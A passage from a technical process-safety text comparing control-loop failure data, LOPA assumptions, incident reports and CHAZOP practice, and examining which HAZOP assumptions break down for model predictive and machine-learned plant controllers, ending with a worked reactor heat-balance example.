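A much longer set of records comes from OREDA, a reliability database that oil companies set up for offshore equipment. According to the French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation*, OREDA attributed failures of automatic control and safety systems at ten oil groups between 1981 and 2009 as follows:

| | OREDA | Flow loop from Anyakora's rates |
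|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 42% | 74% |
| Logic or controller | 8% | 9% |
| Actuators or valves | 50% | 18% |

The controller's share is almost the same in both surveys, although the hardware had changed greatly. The comparison is rough, though, because OREDA includes safety systems, whose valves may stand still for months, and its sample covered 987 sensor models and 907 valve models but only ten logic unit models. The difference between sensors and valves may also reflect the dirty fluids and blocked impulse lines in the earlier survey.

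Judging by both sets of figures, a HAZOP team should expect most loop failures to begin outside the controller. Controller failures do not necessarily matter less, because a single logic unit may serve many loops, so a fault in it can have wider effects than a sensor fault.

### Once in ten years

Safety engineers today commonly assume that a control loop fails dangerously once every ten years. They use this figure in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of its cause by the probability that each safeguard fails.

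Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through an example in which a level loop fails and a vessel overfills. The relief valve has a 0.01 probability of failing, and someone is nearby a tenth of the time. Beedle assumes that the vessel would then rupture and the contents ignite, so the frequency of a fatal accident is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year

or once in 10,000 years, before allowing for a separate high-pressure trip.

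Anyakora's average flow loop had 34 times as many faults as this assumption allows, mainly because the two figures count different things. At Works A, Anyakora recorded about 2,600 faults in the main types of instrument and their impulse lines in less than six months, or 15 a day. The plant could not have operated if each fault had created a serious hazard.

An illustrative calculation shows how the gap could arise. If 77 per cent of the 3.4 faults a year were definite failures, as at Works A, that leaves 2.6 a year. If half of those moved the valve in the dangerous direction, that leaves 1.3. The LOPA figure would then be right if one in 13 of these was severe and fast enough to cause the hazard before someone corrected it. The half and the one in 13 are assumptions, since the survey recorded neither the direction of most faults nor their consequences.

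Beedle gives a similar reason for thinking that even 0.1 dangerous failures per loop a year may be too high. Gradual drift is more common than sudden failure, and operators often have time to correct it. At that rate, a site with 200 control loops would have 20 dangerous failures a year, or one every two to three weeks. After informally questioning LOPA teams and reviewing how often safety trips had to act, Beedle doubts that this matches experience.

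The 0.1 is also a limit set by a rule, so it cannot show how much instruments have improved since 1971. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, does not allow a company to claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour for an ordinary control loop. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is

10⁻⁵ × 8,760 = 0.088 a year

which engineers round to 0.1. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, treats a control system as safety-related if a company relies on a lower rate than this to show that a risk is tolerable. Such a system has to meet stricter requirements.

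Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) reviewed 15 studies of fuel tanks in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. Many of the studies used the limit, 10⁻⁵ an hour, as the failure rate of a tank's automatic level gauge without supporting evidence. One company instead started from all faults, at five a year, and assumed that a tenth were dangerous, which gave 0.5 a year. Chambers and colleagues thought 0.5 too cautious and noted that the company had not justified the one-tenth. A LOPA team would need to know the dangerous fraction to get a dangerous failure rate from a survey such as Anyakora's.

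The figure also does not distinguish between high, low and frozen. A team that assigns 0.1 a year to the separator's outlet valve opening and another 0.1 to it closing has assumed that dangerous failures are equally common in both directions. For a frozen valve, the team would still have to estimate how likely the inflow is to change.

### Wrong outputs from working controllers

Failure surveys mainly count broken parts, so they provide much less information about a controller that works as designed but moves a valve the wrong way for the situation. Anyakora's survey would have counted a case like Isaac's heater with a burst coil only if an operator had blamed the instruments. The fitter would then have found no fault, and the case would have been among the 23 per cent recorded as incidents.

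Controller settings are a separate category, which presumably covers tuning and is the closest thing to a count of poor control decisions. Anyakora recorded 84 settings faults on 1,231 controllers, or 0.14 per controller per year, about half the rate of faults in the controllers themselves. A badly tuned controller can make a loop swing or respond too slowly even when no part has failed. The survey does not describe how these controllers moved their valves.

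Failure rates also leave out sensors that were never installed. The French Ministry of Ecology examined 345 accidents involving sensors in four industries and judged that a suitable sensor could have prevented or limited 150 of them. The ministry's database is also incomplete, because it counts accidents but not the many hours in which instruments worked.

Two of the four plants at Works B were under computer control and could have provided early evidence about programmed controllers, but Anyakora gave no separate fault rate for the computers and took care not to attribute their faults to the instruments. Controllers at Works B had 1.80 faults a year, about seven times the rate at Works A, and most of them worked with a control computer. Anyakora thought that people probably judged these controllers more strictly because they were on critical loops. Fifteen faults on 21 controllers are too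 few to show whether the computers contributed to the higher rate.

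## Incident reports on valves and computer control

Incident reports can show failures that a HAZOP team would have thought too unlikely to record. Cox, Dee and Ogle argue in *When the Fail Open Valve Fails Closed* that hazard reviews depend on people's judgement of which failures are reasonable, and that existing safeguards can make a plant seem less vulnerable than it is. Teams may then disregard failures they consider "unlikely" or even "impossible". Their example is a reactor that lost its cooling because a valve designed to fail open stayed closed.

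### A cooling valve that stayed closed

AIChE's *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?* (2020) describes an incident in a batch process. Steam heated the batch to its reaction temperature, and chilled water then held it there. The chilled-water valve needed air pressure to close, so a loss of air would have opened it.

On the day of the accident, the temperature rose and set off an alarm. The operator checked the control screen, which showed a fully open signal to the valve. A second alarm then reported low cooling-water flow. The operator could not find the fault in seven minutes and did not open the emergency cooling bypass. The shutdown system dumped the batch into a containment pit, causing a release to the environment but no injuries.

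A linkage between the actuator and the positioner had broken. The positioner uses this linkage to measure the valve's position, and without it the closed valve registered as open. The positioner presumably made no correction, so air kept holding the valve shut.

In this incident, the commanded and measured positions would both have indicated an open valve, so the comparison Anyakora had expected to reveal a jammed valve would have shown no discrepancy. The low-flow alarm was correct because it was based on a measurement of the water flow.

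As with the separator's outlet valve, the worksheet still needs a row in which the valve ends up in the position opposite to the one marked on the drawing. If the safeguard is an operator opening the bypass, the team has to judge whether the operator will recognise the problem in time. HSE gives a typical failure probability of 0.1 for operator action in a well-designed system, but this may be too low when the screen contradicts the alarm.

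A single accident shows that a fail-open valve can stay closed, but it doesn't establish a failure rate. When something goes wrong, such valves may still open far more often than they stay closed.

### Valves that share a card or a signal

Each controller on a pneumatic panel is a separate instrument, but in a computer control system the controllers are programs, and one output card converts their results into currents for several valves. The New South Wales Department of Planning's warning about failed cards therefore applies to all the valves on a card together.

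Suppose one card serves two valves. The valve on the high-pressure separator's liquid outlet fails closed. The valve on the low-pressure separator's gas outlet fails open and needs full current to close.

| Card output | Liquid outlet valve | Gas outlet valve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No current | Closes | Opens | The high-pressure separator overfills |
| Full current | Opens | Closes | Gas breaks through and can leave only through the relief valve |
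| Frozen | Stays put | Stays put | Nothing until the flows change |

An ordinary worksheet would consider each valve separately. If only the liquid valve is open, some of the gas that breaks through can leave by the gas outlet. If only the gas valve is closed, the relief valve has to handle just the normal gas flow. If both failures happen together, the relief valve has to handle all the gas that breaks through. An engineer who assumed that the gas outlet would stay at its usual opening could have chosen too small a relief valve.

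Ignoring such combinations makes sense when the controllers are independent. If each fails dangerously at a rate λ and stays failed for a time τ, both are in a failed state together at a rate of about

2 × λ² × τ

With 0.1 dangerous failures a year for each valve and a repair time of one day, independent failures would overlap at a rate of 2 × 0.1² / 365 a year, or about once in 18,000 years. If a shared card sent full current to both valves only once in 100 years, it would cause them to fail together about 180 times as often. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a team needs to know which valves share a card.

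A backup processor may not solve the problem. HSE warns that identical processors monitoring each other are extremely vulnerable to common-mode failure, in which one cause makes both fail. For example, a programming error can produce the same wrong output in each.

Computer control can also make a valve respond to equipment outside its own loop. The French Ministry of Ecology describes a 1997 accident at an ammonia plant in which an electrical fault caused a false signal that a compressor had shut down. In response, the control system closed the valve that drained liquid ammonia from a scrubber. The scrubber filled, and liquid ammonia escaped through the system that normally released waste gases. The leak affected operators working nearby.

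A worksheet could describe this as "liquid valve closed", but a team checking the scrubber's level transmitter, controller and valve would not find the cause. After the accident, the plant replaced the compressor signal with a safety system independent of the process controller. It also replaced the local level control with a centralised system that had an alarm.

### Held outputs and restarts

Unlike a simple analogue controller, a digital controller can detect that a lost signal is invalid, and an engineer can choose how it responds. Depending on the controller, the output may hold its last value, move to a preset value or follow the bad reading, so a "frozen" output can result from a software setting.

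Holding the output prevents a momentary fault from disturbing the plant, but it can also keep the valve in an extreme position. Isaac warned that a lock could do the same.

These settings may not appear on the HAZOP team's drawing. The New South Wales Department of Planning places the HAZOP in final design, before construction, when the control program may be unfinished. If someone later changes the response to a bad reading from "hold" to "close", the worksheet becomes wrong even though the drawing is still correct.

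The state of the plant after a power failure can also depend on the controller's settings. LANL notes that most digital controllers offer several ways to restart. They may also offer setpoint tracking, which makes the setpoint follow the measurement while the controller is not in automatic mode, so that the valve does not move suddenly when automatic control resumes.

Suppose the separator's controller loses power for just under two and a half minutes. Its outlet valve closes, the inflow continues at 40 m³ an hour, and the level rises by 0.4 metres. The result when power returns depends on the restart setting:

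| Restart setting | What the valve does | What happens to the level |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, zero output | Stays closed | Keeps rising until someone or the shutdown system acts |
| Manual, last output before the failure | Returns to half open | Stays about 0.4 metres too high while the inflow is steady |
| Automatic, original setpoint | Opens further than half, then returns | Returns to normal |
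| Automatic, setpoint matched to the current level | Settles at about half open | Stays 0.4 metres too high |

The first two outcomes resemble "low" and "frozen". In the last one, the controller still responds to changes in the inflow but keeps the level at the wrong value, which none of the three entries describes. All four cases began with the same loss of power.

LANL also warns that some digital controllers have an "unpredictable" failure mode. An engineer can usually tell from a pneumatic controller's mechanism that a blocked nozzle raises the output and a lost air supply lowers it. The effect of a fault in a digital controller may depend on the program and on what the processor was doing at the time. LANL recommends features such as self-diagnostics, internal redundancy, event recording and alarms.

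The warning concerns only some controllers, and LANL gives no failure rates to support it. An unpredictable fault can still leave a single valve open, closed or frozen, but a team can't tell from the fault which to expect, or whether other valves will move at the same time.

*Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, an ICI safety newsletter (Kletz, 1981), describes a microprocessor on one of the company's plants that was supposed to switch off all its output signals after a power failure of more than 20 seconds. Instead, it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps. "Output high" would describe each valve correctly, but a team that considered the valves one at a time would miss the effect of opening them all while the pumps restarted.

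### Systems that worked as specified

Kletz thought the most serious hazards of computer control probably came from not understanding what the computer would do. At another company, engineers had programmed a batch reactor's computer to sound an alarm and leave all controls unchanged if a fault occurred on the plant. When it received a signal that the oil level in a gearbox was low, it sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were.

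Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling-water flow to the condenser, so the flow stayed low. Operators checked the gearbox and found the oil level normal, but by then the reactor had overheated. Its relief valve opened and discharged the contents to the atmosphere.

The oil-level signal was false, so that instrument may have been faulty, but the computer and the cooling controls worked as designed. In worksheet terms, the cooling output was frozen, but it froze because the computer was programmed to respond that way to a signal from a gearbox.

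Unlike the separator, a batch reactor with a frozen valve can become dangerous without any outside disturbance, because it may need more cooling as the reaction proceeds. If C is the heat needed to warm the batch by 1°C, the temperature rises at a rate of

(heat released − heat removed) / C

Suppose a 10-tonne batch needs 20,000 kJ to warm by 1°C. The reaction releases heat at 500 kW, and the frozen cooling flow removes only 100 kW. If nothing boils, the remaining 400 kW warms the batch by 0.02°C a second, or 12°C in ten minutes. The temperature will rise faster if the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter.

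A HAZOP-type study had missed this case. Kletz explained that the team had treated the computer as a "black box", without understanding how it worked. With a row for "cooling output frozen", the team could have found the hazard if they had considered the moment after the catalyst went in, but they would not have learned from that row that a false gearbox signal could cause the freeze.

The cause matters when a team estimates how often the accident will happen:

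frequency of accident = frequency of false signals × fraction of time when a held output is dangerous

If the gearbox signal is false once every two years, and frozen outputs are dangerous for one hour of a 24-hour batch, the accident will happen 0.5 / 24 times a year, or once in 48 years. If 50 equally unreliable signals can freeze the outputs in the same way, it will happen about once a year. The instruction to freeze everything after any fault makes the reactor vulnerable to failures of instruments unrelated to cooling.

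Kletz objected to such blanket instructions. A response that is safe during start-up may be dangerous later in the batch, so engineers should consider each fault in each operating mode.

*Control*, a chapter of Kletz's book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a simpler system in which no instrument failed. A site used a water supply for firefighting because its pressure was normally high enough. If the pressure fell, an alarm would sound and another supply would become available. Someone isolated the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the line prevented the alarm from sounding.

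The instrument measured the pressure correctly, but the pressure did not show whether water was available. The trapped pressure would probably have fallen as soon as someone used a hose, so the alarm might have sounded only once a fire had started. None of the terms "high", "low" and "frozen" describes this problem, because the reading was correct and the alarm was working.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* argues that losses in which every component works as designed are becoming more common and more important. Kletz's reactor shows that a similar problem existed by 1981, but two cases are too few to show whether such losses have increased.

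### HSE's counts of causes

HSE began collecting reports to find out how often different causes occurred. *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant*, a late-1980s HSE paper by P. G. Jones, describes about fifty reports gathered over a few months. About half involved software problems, in which Jones included inadequate specifications. About a third involved information exchange between operators and computers, and about a third involved maintenance. Only 10 per cent were traceable to computer hardware. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some incidents must have had more than one cause.

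Jones later classified an early group of incidents under eight headings in *Computers in Chemical Plant*. HSE published a related analysis as a booklet in 1995 and kept the analysis unchanged in *Out of control* (2003). FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the booklet's figures for 34 incidents. The table combines some of Jones's headings to match the booklet, and its incident counts are calculated from the booklet's percentages.

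| Main cause | Jones's second paper | *Out of control* | Incidents in *Out of control* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Over 40% | 44% | 15 |
| Design and implementation | Over 10% | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | Over 5% | 6% | 2 |
| Operation and maintenance | Over 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Changes after commissioning | Over 10% | 20% | 7 |

By these counts, 22 of the 34 incidents had their main cause in place before the system began operating. A specification error can make a system do the wrong thing even when every component works. Replacing a card will not correct the error, so the same conditions can cause the same accident again.

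The share due to later changes also matters for HAZOP, because a worksheet completed before construction cannot cover a program change made years afterwards unless the company reviews the change and updates the study.

The sample is too small for precise percentages. If the 34 incidents were a random sample, the uncertainty in the specification share would be roughly

1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 34) = 0.17

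so the true share could lie between about 27 and 61 per cent. The incidents were not a random sample, however, because HSE could study only those that came to its attention. Jones noted that companies often did not report near-misses and that HSE's older records lacked enough detail about control systems. Jones also refers to machinery as well as process plants, so the percentages may not apply to control loops alone.

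The French Ministry of Ecology studied a larger set of 325 accidents up to 2012. In 275 of them, a control system or the people supervising it had failed, while the other 50 involved missing or insufficient automation. Hardware such as computers and electronic cards played a part in 49 per cent of the 275, the link between operators and machines in 41 per cent, and data transmission in 14 per cent.

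The French hardware share is nearly five times Jones's 10 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. Jones counted incidents traceable to hardware faults, while the ministry counted components involved in an accident and included software failures among component failures. A programming error could therefore appear in the French hardware figure even if no electronic part had failed.

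More than half the French accidents happened outside normal operation, in phases such as maintenance and restart, so HAZOP teams have reason to consider control failures in those phases as well as at steady state. Because the database contains only accidents, it does not show how much more dangerous those phases are.

The average annual number of these accidents tripled between 1992–2001 and 2002–2012. The ministry suggests that the spread of centralised control may explain the increase. Without a count of the systems in use, the figures can't show whether each system became more or less likely to cause an accident.

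These studies also do not count the accidents that computer control prevented. A held output that keeps a plant steady through a brief signal fault is unlikely to lead to an incident report. Case reports can identify hazards for a team to consider, but the team needs operating records to estimate how often those hazards occur.

### CHAZOP and enhanced HAZOP

Kletz's advice after the reactor accident already contained the main idea of a CHAZOP. He advised teams to find out exactly what the computer will do for each deviation, including a loss of power or of an input or output signal. They should then work out the consequences and, if these are dangerous, consider changing the computer's instructions or adding an independent backup.

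Margetts (1987) proposed formal procedures for assessing the hardware and software of programmable controllers, from specification to maintenance. The example was a reactor with a programmable trip that could release the reactor's contents into a tank of cold water. The backup was a bursting disc, which breaks under excessive pressure and has no software, so a programming error in the trip would not disable it.

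By the early 1990s, engineers were adapting HAZOP to computer control. Kaiser and Bearrow (1994) presented one approach, *Hazop Techniques For Computer Based Control Systems*, at an American process safety symposium. *Computer Control and Human Error* (Kletz, Chung and colleagues, 1995) combines accident reports with a review of methods. According to the publisher's summary, it compares several CHAZOP frameworks that engineers and researchers had suggested, so there was apparently no single accepted method at the time.

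The book's incidents also involve mistakes in data entry, operators who did not know that someone had changed a program, and unauthorised interference with equipment connected to the computer. A team that records only "output high" has no reason to ask who can change a setting or how operators will learn about the change.

*Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study*, a chapter in the 2015 edition of the British HAZOP guide, describes two levels of study for computer-controlled plants. An enhanced HAZOP presumably adds questions about the computer to the ordinary review, while a CHAZOP is a full examination of the computer system. The chapter also explains why a hazard study is needed before the detailed HAZOP.

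HSE's guidance lists control system failures that designers should consider. Applied to the separators, the list leads to questions that the three entries leave out:

| Failure | Question for the team | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Power to inputs and outputs | Which signals disappear together? | The outlet valve closes and the level display goes blank |
| Input signal outside its range | Does the controller hold its output, use a preset value or follow the signal? | The outlet valve stays at its last opening |
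| Output card | Which other valves does the card serve? | The liquid and gas outlets both move |
| Processor | What does the backup do, and does it run the same program? | The backup repeats the same wrong output |
| Communications | Which parts keep working, and what do operators see? | The level loop keeps working, but the screen shows an old reading |

The answers can still end with a valve that is open, closed or frozen, but they also include what else has failed, whether operators can see it and what will happen when the system recovers. A CHAZOP would probably have found the blanket instruction in Kletz's reactor, but it would have found the broken linkage on the cooling valve only if the team had examined the positioner as well as the computer.

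It is unclear how many plants use CHAZOP today, or how thoroughly. The New South Wales and British guidance shows only that the method is established. HSE goes further in its guidance on learning systems that control a process directly, which it describes as "novel", and asks for an adequate assessment of their risks.

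## Which assumptions about simple hardware fail for learned controllers

A HAZOP team that records a loop failure as output high, low or frozen makes assumptions about the controller. None of the HAZOP texts discussed so far lists them, so the seven below are inferred from how pneumatic and analogue loops work. Some were only roughly true of those loops, and others already held less well for programmed controllers that do not learn.

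### Four kinds of controller

A digital single-loop controller does the same job as a pneumatic controller, but a program calculates the output. AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016) puts such loops in a layer called regulatory control, which manages individual variables. A higher layer, advanced process control, coordinates several variables, often by changing the setpoints of the regulatory loops.

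Model predictive control (MPC) usually works in this higher layer. Badgwell and Qin (2002), in *Industrial Model Predictive Control*, define it as a class of algorithms that use an explicit process model to calculate the best series of future moves. The controller repeats four steps:

1. Read the measurements and estimate the current state of the plant.
2. Use the model to predict how the plant would respond to different series of moves.
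3. Find the series with the lowest cost that keeps the plant within its limits.
4. Make the first move in the series, then start again.

A common form of the cost is

cost = sum of (predicted value − target)² + w × sum of (move)²

where the engineer chooses w to discourage large moves. McBul, of the company Rockwell Automation, wrote in 2025 that MPC runs only every few minutes, whereas an ordinary digital loop typically recalculates its output every second or faster.

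*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes learning a model of the plant, which a method such as MPC can then use, from learning the controller itself. Here, "learned controller" means only the second. A learned controller that sets setpoints replaces MPC, and one that sets valves replaces the ordinary loops.

In the table, "holds" means an assumption is about as good as it was for a pneumatic loop, and "partly" means it fails in some common situations. Both learned controllers have several outputs.

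| Assumption | Digital single loop | MPC | Learned, sets setpoints | Learned, sets valves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller has one output | Partly: loops may share a card | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A failed output rests at a limit or stays put | Partly: it may go to a preset value | Fails, unless the program stops | Fails, unless the program stops | Fails, unless the program stops |
| The direction of action is fixed and known | Holds | Partly: it depends on which limits apply | Fails | Fails |
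| A bad measurement harms only its own loop | Partly: programs may share a reading | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Loss of energy defines a safe state | Partly: restart settings matter | Partly: the valves may lose nothing | Partly: the valves may lose nothing | Partly: there may be no ordinary loops to take over |
| Behaviour changes only when someone changes hardware or settings | Holds, if settings include the program | Holds, but the model can become outdated | Fails if it keeps learning | Fails if it keeps learning |
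| Failure means a broken part, so an unbroken controller is right | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### One controller, several outputs

A pneumatic controller has one output pipe leading to one valve, so "What if the output goes high?" is a complete question. A digital single loop also calculates one output, but a faulty output card can move the valves of several loops together.

With MPC, the question is no longer complete. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, point out that MPC software can move hundreds of valves at once to regulate hundreds of measurements. If each of n outputs can be working, high, low or frozen, the number of combinations with at least one failure is

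4ⁿ − 1

A worksheet that takes n outputs one at a time has only 3n rows. Two outputs get six rows for 15 possible failure combinations, and ten outputs get 30 rows for more than a million.

A team could ignore most of these combinations, because many have the same consequence or are very unlikely, but it would need to know which outputs tend to move together. On a pneumatic plant, a drawing of the air supply shows much of this. With a multivariable controller, which outputs move together depends on the calculation and on the state of the plant at the time.

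McBul advises against running model predictive control (MPC) more than about twice a minute, because it would then move too many variables at once for operators to make sense of the data.

### Outputs that settle between the limits

In a pneumatic loop, integral action drives the output to one of its limits when a false reading persists, and a jammed part holds the output where it was. The output rarely settled at other values after a fault. Digital loops made this more common, because an engineer can preset any value for the output to take after a fault.

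If the program of a multivariable controller stops, its outputs may freeze, and the HAZOP entry "output frozen" still applies. If the program keeps running with a wrong model or wrong readings, its outputs can settle anywhere or keep moving. A learned controller may have no integral action to drive its output to a limit when an error persists. It computes an output for every set of readings, including false ones, and a wrong output of 52 per cent can look normal.

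An output at its limit is also a less reliable sign of trouble than it used to be. *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012) quotes an engineer whose company uses advanced control to push a process against its constraints "simultaneously and continuously". If one constraint is the size of a valve, the controller may keep it fully open for days because this gives the most product.

### The direction of action

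An engineer sets a pneumatic controller to be direct-acting or reverse-acting, so a false high reading always moves its output in the same direction. Digital single-loop controllers have the same setting. A HAZOP team can therefore tell from the drawing that a false high level reading will open the separator's outlet valve.

In most MPC, the model fixes how each valve affects each measurement, but the controller can still respond to the same reading in different ways. If a reactor's temperature reads too high, the controller may open the coolant valve and leave the feed alone, but if the coolant valve is already fully open, the controller has to cut the feed. A HAZOP team that asks what a false high temperature reading does to the feed valve therefore needs to know how far open the coolant valve is.

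With a learned controller, the direction itself may vary. Its output u is a function of all the readings,

u = f(y₁, y₂, ..., yₙ)

and nothing in the general form of f makes u always rise or always fall with y₁. This can be useful. During start-up, a small rise in temperature may show that the reaction has begun and the reactor can take more feed, while at full load the same rise calls for less. But no one has chosen the direction for each situation, so a team cannot read it from a drawing or a settings sheet. Engineers can test the rule by changing one reading at a time. With ten readings and only five values for each, though, a complete test would need 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, cases.

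### How one bad measurement spreads

A pneumatic transmitter sends its signal to one controller, which moves one valve. A fault in this loop can still affect other loops through the process, as the ammonia droplets did in ICI's nitric acid plant, but the other controllers receive correct readings of their own variables. A single digital loop is similar unless the program also uses a reading for another purpose, as in Kletz's batch reactor, where the program held the cooling constant in response to a signal from a gearbox.

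A multivariable controller uses each reading to calculate several outputs. Near one operating point, its response to a temperature error e is roughly

change in feed valve = a × e

change in coolant valve = b × e

For a single loop that controls temperature with coolant, a is zero. Suppose a controller that uses both valves has an a of −2 per cent per kelvin and a b of +2. If the temperature reading sticks 4 K below the setpoint, the controller opens the feed valve by 8 per cent and closes the coolant valve by 8 per cent. Both moves heat the reactor, and neither valve moves back because the reading is stuck.

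This assumption matters because, at Anyakora's average fault rates, nearly three-quarters of the faults in a flow loop were in the measurement. *Data-based fault-tolerant model predictive control of a complex industrial dearomatization process* describes sensor and actuator faults as common in complex processes such as oil refining. It tests a form of MPC designed to keep working despite such faults, so engineers who build these controllers recognise the problem. Having many readings can be an advantage, because a program can compare them and reject one that disagrees with the rest, while a simple pneumatic controller has nothing to compare its reading with.

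### Loss of energy

The assumption that valves move to their fail positions when a pneumatic loop loses its air holds better than most for learned controllers, because the springs that move the valves work the same way with any controller.

A valve's fail position does not cover a controller that loses power while the valves keep their air and signals. If an MPC computer stops, the ordinary loops carry on and no valve goes to its fail position. According to Emerson, MPC on a separate supervisory computer needed watchdog timers, which check that the program is still running, and "shed" logic, which handles the failure if it is not. Emerson sells a system with MPC built in and presents avoiding this extra engineering as an advantage. Such a watchdog detects a program that has stopped, but not one that is running and sending wrong outputs.

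A learned controller that sets valves directly may have no ordinary loops to fall back on. Its designers then have to decide what every valve should do when the controller stops. For the reactor, holding both valves in position is acceptable only while the heat produced equals the heat removed. Closing the feed valve and opening the coolant valve is safer for the reactor but could upset the equipment downstream.

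The assumption that removing energy makes a plant safe has also failed where no learned controller was involved. *Practical Implementation of System Safety Approaches and STAMP* (Crowley, 2017) describes a North Sea complex of four linked platforms. Several components failed in one part of the control and shutdown system, which "failed safe" by starting the highest level of shutdown and cutting the main power to the whole complex. The emergency generators did not work. There was no gas, but the system was responding as if there were gas in a safe area, which prevented the main generators from restarting. The crew spent nearly two days with very limited life support, though no one was hurt.

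The designers assumed that shutting down was always safe. For simplicity, they also configured the system as if everything stood in one place, although the accommodation was 150 metres from the nearest production equipment.

### Changes in the controller and in the plant

A pneumatic controller responds the same way from day to day unless someone adjusts it or a part wears. So does a digital loop, unless someone changes its settings or program or a part wears. A HAZOP team can therefore study the controller once and ask the company to review later changes.

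The rule in an MPC program can stay the same while the plant changes. Leveson and Stephanopoulos give as examples a catalyst losing activity, heat exchangers fouling and flow systems leaking. The program's model then predicts the plant's response incorrectly, and the controller's corrections may be ineffective or harmful. A pneumatic controller is subject to the same changes, but it has no model to become outdated. It keeps moving the valve until the reading returns to the setpoint.

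Learned controllers have this problem too, because old plant records may not describe the current plant. Himmel and colleagues note that collecting new data often means stopping production, which a plant with tight margins may not be able to afford. They also describe three times at which learning can happen:

| When learning happens | What it means for the worksheet |
|---|---|
| Before the controller starts work | The rule is fixed, so the team can study the version that will run |
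| Between runs, for example after each batch | The rule may change many times a year, with a chance to check each version |
| While the controller is running | The rule may change before anyone can review it |

The assumption fails completely in the last two rows, because a normal day's operation can change how the controller responds to a fault. Companies can avoid this by training the controller first and then keeping its rule fixed. Each retraining then counts as a change to the plant, which the company can review like any other.

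### Controllers that are wrong but not broken

HAZOP worksheets record a loop as "failed", which suggests a broken part that someone could find and replace. This was a useful approximation for a pneumatic loop. The controller's rule was so simple that an engineer could see what a working controller would do, and exceptions such as Isaac's heater with a burst coil were few enough to consider one by one.

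Leveson and Stephanopoulos reject the approximation for modern plants. They argue that HAZOP, fault trees and similar methods treat accidents as chains of failure events, and so rest on the assumption that a plant will not have accidents if its components do not fail. Their main example is Kletz's reactor, in which the software did what its specification required. They call boxes labelled "Software Fails" in fault trees useless and misleading, because software is a design without physical parts, which can be wrong from the start but cannot wear out.

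One proposal is to treat safety as a control problem. The analyst states the limits that the plant must stay within, such as a maximum reactor temperature, then asks whether each controller can enforce them. To do so, a controller needs a goal, the ability to affect the plant, a model of the plant and a way to know the plant's current state. A controller can lack any of the last three without a broken part. For instance, its model may leave out some states of the plant or take no account of a failed component.

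A learned controller may contain no separate model, but its rule reflects the data or simulator its designers used. If neither included a blocked coolant line, the rule has no tested response to one. The controller's goal can also be wrong. If its score rewards production and gives too little weight to temperature, the controller will favor production over controlling temperature.

Leveson and Stephanopoulos also argue that software which only advises operators is safety-critical. They regard it as part of the control loop because bad advice can lead to an accident. This reasoning applies more strongly to a learned controller that sets setpoints, since the ordinary loops act on those setpoints without anyone having to accept them first.

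Leveson argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that, unless the computer hardware breaks, software causes losses by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. The developers may have misunderstood the plant or left out some of its possible states. The paper adds that introducing AI into process control will worsen existing problems, particularly for operators who have to supervise automation they find hard to understand. It gives no examples of this from plants with learned controllers.

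Its main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after replacing the catalyst. Based on tests of an earlier version of the catalyst, the company believed that ethylbenzene could not react with it, but the catalyst's composition had since changed. The two reacted and produced gas. A high liquid level then made a protective system close the outlet to the flare, which kept liquid out of the flare but also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

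Leveson says the protective equipment worked as designed until the vessels burst. The control system was set up for normal operation and gave little help during start-up, when operators needed it most. A worksheet could record "gas outlet closed", but that entry would not show that the valve had closed because a safeguard worked.

*Assessment of Hazard Analysis and Implementation of STPA in Process Industry* (Chahal and Mohammed, 2019) describes a smaller case with two safeguards. A terminal was loading liquefied natural gas onto a ship through pipelines about 1.5 km long. An emergency signal from the ship closed the valves at the loading arms within five seconds. A dump valve opened into a drum to relieve the pressure surge. The drum filled so quickly that its high-level protection closed the valves upstream of the dump valve, which cancelled the surge protection even though each function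 had worked as designed.

Chahal and Mohammed say that a conventional HAZOP could not have identified this error. That claim seems too strong. A team that applied "more level" to the drum while the dump valve was open could have found it, although a team that studied the drum at steady state probably would not have.

The argument also applies to simple loops. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods* (2025) examines level control in a continuous casting mould and finds that a delayed actuator or an inaccurate sensor can contribute to an overflow while technically functioning. Anyakora's fitters might have called either one a fault, so the number of accidents "without component failure" depends partly on how broadly an analyst defines failure.

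### A reactor with two wrong outputs

A reactor makes 1 MW of heat and its coolant removes 1 MW, so its temperature is steady. It takes 25 MJ to warm the reactor and its contents by 1 K. The feed valve is 50 per cent open and the coolant valve 60 per cent.

A learned controller sets the feed and coolant valves. In its training data, a certain pattern of readings meant that the catalyst was losing activity. The reaction was then making less heat, so the right response was more feed and less coolant. Now the catalyst is fresh, but a change in feed composition has produced the same pattern. The controller moves the feed valve to 58 per cent and the coolant valve to 52 per cent.

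If heat is proportional to each valve's opening,

heat made = 58 / 50 × 1 MW = 1.16 MW

heat removed = 52 / 60 × 1 MW = 0.87 MW

The remaining 0.29 MW warms the reactor by about 0.012 K a second (0.29 / 25), or 0.7 K a minute. The table compares this rate with each move on its own and with a closed coolant valve.

| Feed valve | Coolant valve | Warming per minute | Worksheet entry |
|---|---|---|---|
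| 58% | 60% | 0.4 K | None |
| 50% | 52% | 0.3 K | None |
| 58% | 52% | 0.7 K | None |
| 50% | Closed | 2.4 K | Coolant output low |

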